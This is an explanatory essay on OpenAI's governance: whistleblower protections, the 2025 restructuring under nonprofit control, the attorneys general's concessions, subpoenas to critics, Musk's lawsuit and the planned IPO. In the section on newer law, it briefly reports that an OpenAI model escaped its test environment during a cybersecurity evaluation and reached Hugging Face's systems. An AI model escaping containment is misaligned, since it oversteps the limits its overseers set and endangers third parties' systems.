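Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the letter's signatories gave few details. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. A commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, likewise found little in the letter about the substantial issues with AI and urged the signatories to start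 speaking out themselves.

Platformer suggested that their contracts might forbid them to say more. This is plausible in Kokotajlo's case, because he had avoided the nondisparagement agreement but still had confidentiality obligations when TIME profiled him. Outsiders cannot check it, since people could have written the same letter whether or not they had alarming secrets. At least one signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about, but signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should protect employees who might need to give a warning. The letter is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was doing anything dangerous, but the case for protecting whistleblowers does not depend on that.

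### What newer law has changed

The last of the four premises has changed the most. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects some employees who warn of dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

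The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, a standard that already applies to federal employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of getting them to a vote. The act itself was still a bill in August 2026.

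Sayidali and colleagues show why the gap matters with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk and warned the government beforehand.

The third premise is weaker than it was but mostly still holds. OpenAI gave up its nondisparagement agreements voluntarily, and Bullock and Arnold point out that its promise left other companies free to write similar ones. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and the federal bill would make any waiver of its protections unenforceable. However, the federal bill would protect warnings about dangers only if employees made them to government officials or within the company. It would not protect an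 employee who went to the press, so the signatories would not get their fourth demand even if Congress passed the bill.

SB 53 also weakens the second premise, because it requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Insiders would probably remain important even under much stricter rules. Bullock and Arnold note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, in an industry that governments already regulate heavily.

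A whistleblower with legal protection may still be unable to prove retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

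California's protections may also be temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from two House members that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed a version that covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees in California would need a federal replacement to keep their current protection.

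## What nonprofit control meant and how the restructuring changed it

The Right to Warn signatories wanted employees to hold AI companies accountable until governments could. OpenAI also had an internal check, the nonprofit that controlled the business. When the company finished restructuring in October 2025, its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" (Taylor, 2025). The following June, the Associated Press story *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* called the company "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026).

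Both descriptions are defensible because control depends on three separate things: who appoints and removes the directors of the business, whose interests those directors must serve, and who can take them to court if they fail. A nonprofit that picks the directors has little influence if the law lets them put profit first, and a duty to the public is weak if nobody can sue to enforce it.

### Four versions of control

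Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board managed the business. The business had an obligation to "humanity as a whole" rather than to shareholders, and its operating agreement encouraged investors to think of their money "in the spirit of donations", as the law professor Jill Horwitz told TIME. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, could act if the nonprofit's directors neglected the mission. The board's formal control was very strong, but when it used that control to fire Altman in 2023, staff and Microsoft forced a reversal within days.

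There were reports of a restructuring in 2024, followed by a proposal in December, but OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company that year. It kept its 2019 structure until 28 October 2025.

Under the December proposal, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. A PBC's directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain, the campaign group behind the letter to the attorneys general, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. OpenAI had not committed to making its mission the new company's stated purpose.

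In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC after all, but it still planned to create the PBC and remove the profit caps. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI was "reversing course" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*), which was true only of control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) more accurately described Altman as "only partway toward his goal" of separating the company from the nonprofit.

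TIME noted that OpenAI did not explain how the nonprofit would exercise this control. In August, campaigners asked whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI did not respond. The table therefore has more gaps for the May arrangement than for the other three.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and removes directors | Whose interests directors must serve | Who can enforce the duty in court |
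|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit, whose own board managed the business | The mission, ahead of investors | Attorneys general, through their power over charities |
| Proposal of December 2024 | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | Shareholders and a public purpose, in balance | Shareholders |
| Revision of May 2025 | The nonprofit, by unspecified means | Shareholders and a public purpose; OpenAI did not say which would come first | Shareholders, and probably attorneys general as far as the nonprofit's control extended |
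| Structure of 28 October 2025 | The Foundation alone appoints; the Foundation or two-thirds of shareholders can remove | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance | Attorneys general for the Foundation's duties and OpenAI's promises to them; shareholders for the balance |

The final structure is much closer to nonprofit control than the December proposal was, but the nonprofit no longer manages the business, as it did under the 2019 structure, and the mission now comes first only on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Before the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it.

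The restructuring's effect on enforcement is less clear. The attorneys general supervise the charity, which now controls less of the business, so their role has shrunk in that respect. But they can also enforce the specific promises OpenAI made to them, and senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly. Not For Private Gain thought this might lead to more oversight in practice than before.

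### The letter to the attorneys general

Booth reported for TIME on the open letter that helped change the December proposal. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and several former OpenAI researchers, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Booth wrote that the letter became public on 23 April 2025. TIME's timeline gives 17 April, probably the date on the letter itself.

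Booth reported the case against the proposal from the letter and interviews with two signatories. It has five premises, some of which OpenAI answered directly in an emailed statement to TIME.

1. *OpenAI exists for the public.* Its founders set it up so that AGI would benefit humanity rather than "the private gain of any person". OpenAI did not dispute this. It said any change would help "the broader public" benefit from AI.
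2. *Nonprofit control protects that purpose.* Stuart Russell told Booth that the nonprofit could shut the company down if it strayed from its mission: "Think of it as an off-switch." OpenAI's statement did not address this power. Altman had himself told Congress in 2023 that the structure kept the company focused on its mission.
3. *The proposal would remove the protection.* Russell said OpenAI was "proposing to disable that off-switch". OpenAI answered that its nonprofit "will be strengthened" and would grow as the business grew.
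4. *Competition is no excuse.* Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice compared OpenAI to a conservation charity that wants to become a logging company because other logging companies exist. OpenAI replied that its business would be a PBC like Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit".
5. *The attorneys general can intervene.* A judge had refused in March to block the conversion at Musk's request, largely because it was doubtful that he had the right to sue. The attorneys general clearly had that right. OpenAI's statement did not cover this point.

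The two sides disagreed most over the third premise, but both claims could be true. OpenAI meant that the nonprofit would be richer, while Russell meant that it would have less power. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, and it could have held a stake that size without any power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The signatories overstated one point when they wrote that the new company would have "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". A PBC's directors must balance those returns against the public purpose, as Booth explained later in the article. The difference might have been small in practice, because only shareholders could have sued over how the directors struck that balance.

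Investors in OpenAI's latest funding round of $40 billion could withdraw half the money if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025, according to Booth. TIME's timeline attributes the whole $40 billion to the Japanese bank SoftBank and puts the deadline in early 2026. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told TIME that the clause might have been meant to "artificially put pressure" on the attorneys general. There is no direct evidence of that, and investors had their own reasons to want uncapped returns. But OpenAI accepted the clause before it had the attorneys general's consent, so it was partly responsible for the pressure it was under.

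### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain traced through the official documents. Its statement calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The campaigners had spent months opposing the plan and one of them worked for Encode AI, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, so they had little reason to flatter the result. The main conditions are:

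- The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The PBC adopts OpenAI's Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.
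- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. OpenAI did not put the Charter's promise in the public benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation, and the campaigners say the promise therefore does not legally bind the company. The corporation's board decides which of its directors are independent.

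TIME reported the Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's board and quoted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in California. It did not mention the Foundation's strongest powers, the safety committee and the special duty on safety decisions. It also quoted Johnston, who objected that the two boards "are nearly identical" and said, "I don't see how having the power to fire yourself constitutes meaningful control."

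The overlap between the two boards is a good argument against relying on the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors. Taylor chairs both boards, and TIME wrote that all but two directors served on both. Not For Private Gain counted only one exception at the time, but noted that the attorneys general required a second within a year, which may explain TIME's figure. The campaigners argued that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments will mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

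Johnston's objection is weaker on safety. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, and a director who serves on both boards has the same legal duty in each role when deciding whether a model is safe to release. That director may still care about the company's success, but cannot lawfully trade safety against it. The attorneys general could also intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Directors on both boards still face a conflict on matters such as lobbying, where the PBC's directors may weigh profit against the mission.

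How well the committee works will depend on its resources and powers. Part-time directors need expert staff to check a company with thousands of employees. Some of the committee's powers apparently rest on a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published when the campaigners wrote.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. TIME valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion and Microsoft's at $135 billion in a company worth $500 billion, which makes them 26% and 27% of the total. Reuters' *TIMELINE-From non-profit roots to for-profit ambitions* (2025) also puts Microsoft's stake at "roughly 27%". If each share carries one vote, the Foundation cannot block a removal alone, because the other shareholders hold 74%. About nine-tenths of their shares would have to back the removal, however, and they could not succeed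 without Microsoft, because the rest of them hold only 47%.

The nonprofit's financial outcome is harder to judge. It gave up all profits above the caps, which could have been enormous if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI. In return it got a larger fixed stake and a warrant, a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

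The departures of May 2024 and the exit agreements, which TIME's timeline omits, are relevant to how well nonprofit control worked. The nonprofit still had full control of the business at the time, but its strong formal powers were not enough to prevent OpenAI from refusing its safety team's requests for compute or threatening departing staff with the loss of their equity.

### The subpoenas to critics

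Between August and early October 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring or signed the August letter asking for transparency about it. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk, who was suing the company.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told TIME that the subpoenas looked like "an attempt to intimidate folks." Emma Ruby-Sachs, who runs the campaign group Eko, pointed to the cost of lawyers for a nonprofit with a small budget. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote that "subpoenas are to be expected" and that critics had made them sound like something they were not.

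Joshua Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", though he thought saying so might put his career at risk. His criticism carries some weight because he had defended OpenAI's need for confidentiality in 2024, when he argued against part of the Right to Warn letter.

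Kwon's explanation is plausible for some groups, since a company may reasonably ask whether the man suing it is also paying its critics. It is less convincing for the San Francisco Foundation. The foundation had joined a coalition in April asking California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, but Bell said it was "not opposed to the conversion", which Musk wanted to undo. Even if OpenAI only wanted information, the subpoenas made it more expensive to criticise the company while regulators were still deciding.

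### Musk's lawsuit, the Foundation and a public offering

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He first sued in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a federal one in August, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI (2024) answered that Musk had agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, and had then demanded majority ownership and absolute control. OpenAI's account is a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity.

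The trial did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. The verdict removed a threat to the restructuring and left the attorneys general as the only outsiders well placed to enforce the mission.

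The Foundation has started to spend money. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion for health research and for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, having earlier committed $25 billion with no time frame (Fortune (2026)). This giving is poor evidence that the Foundation controls OpenAI, because it would also have given money away under the December 2024 proposal.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for the OpenAI Foundation to have an independent chief executive with expertise in safety oversight and a new independent director with similar expertise. The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had named nobody by mid-year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

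It has done better on the second request. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, has joined the Foundation's board, and Taylor expects him to strengthen the safety committee's work (OpenAI Foundation). If Christiano stays off the PBC's board, he would also be one of the two separate directors the attorneys general required.

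OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. O'Brien reported in June 2026 that the company, which investors then valued at $852 billion, had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave the IPO date as the first half of 2027, without naming a source. It also reported that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than expected.

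A public offering would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors does not depend on how many shares it owns. But issuing new shares would reduce its 26% stake, and fundraising since October 2025 has probably done so already. If the stake fell to 15%, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 78% of the other shareholders' votes, compared with 90% at the time of the restructuring.
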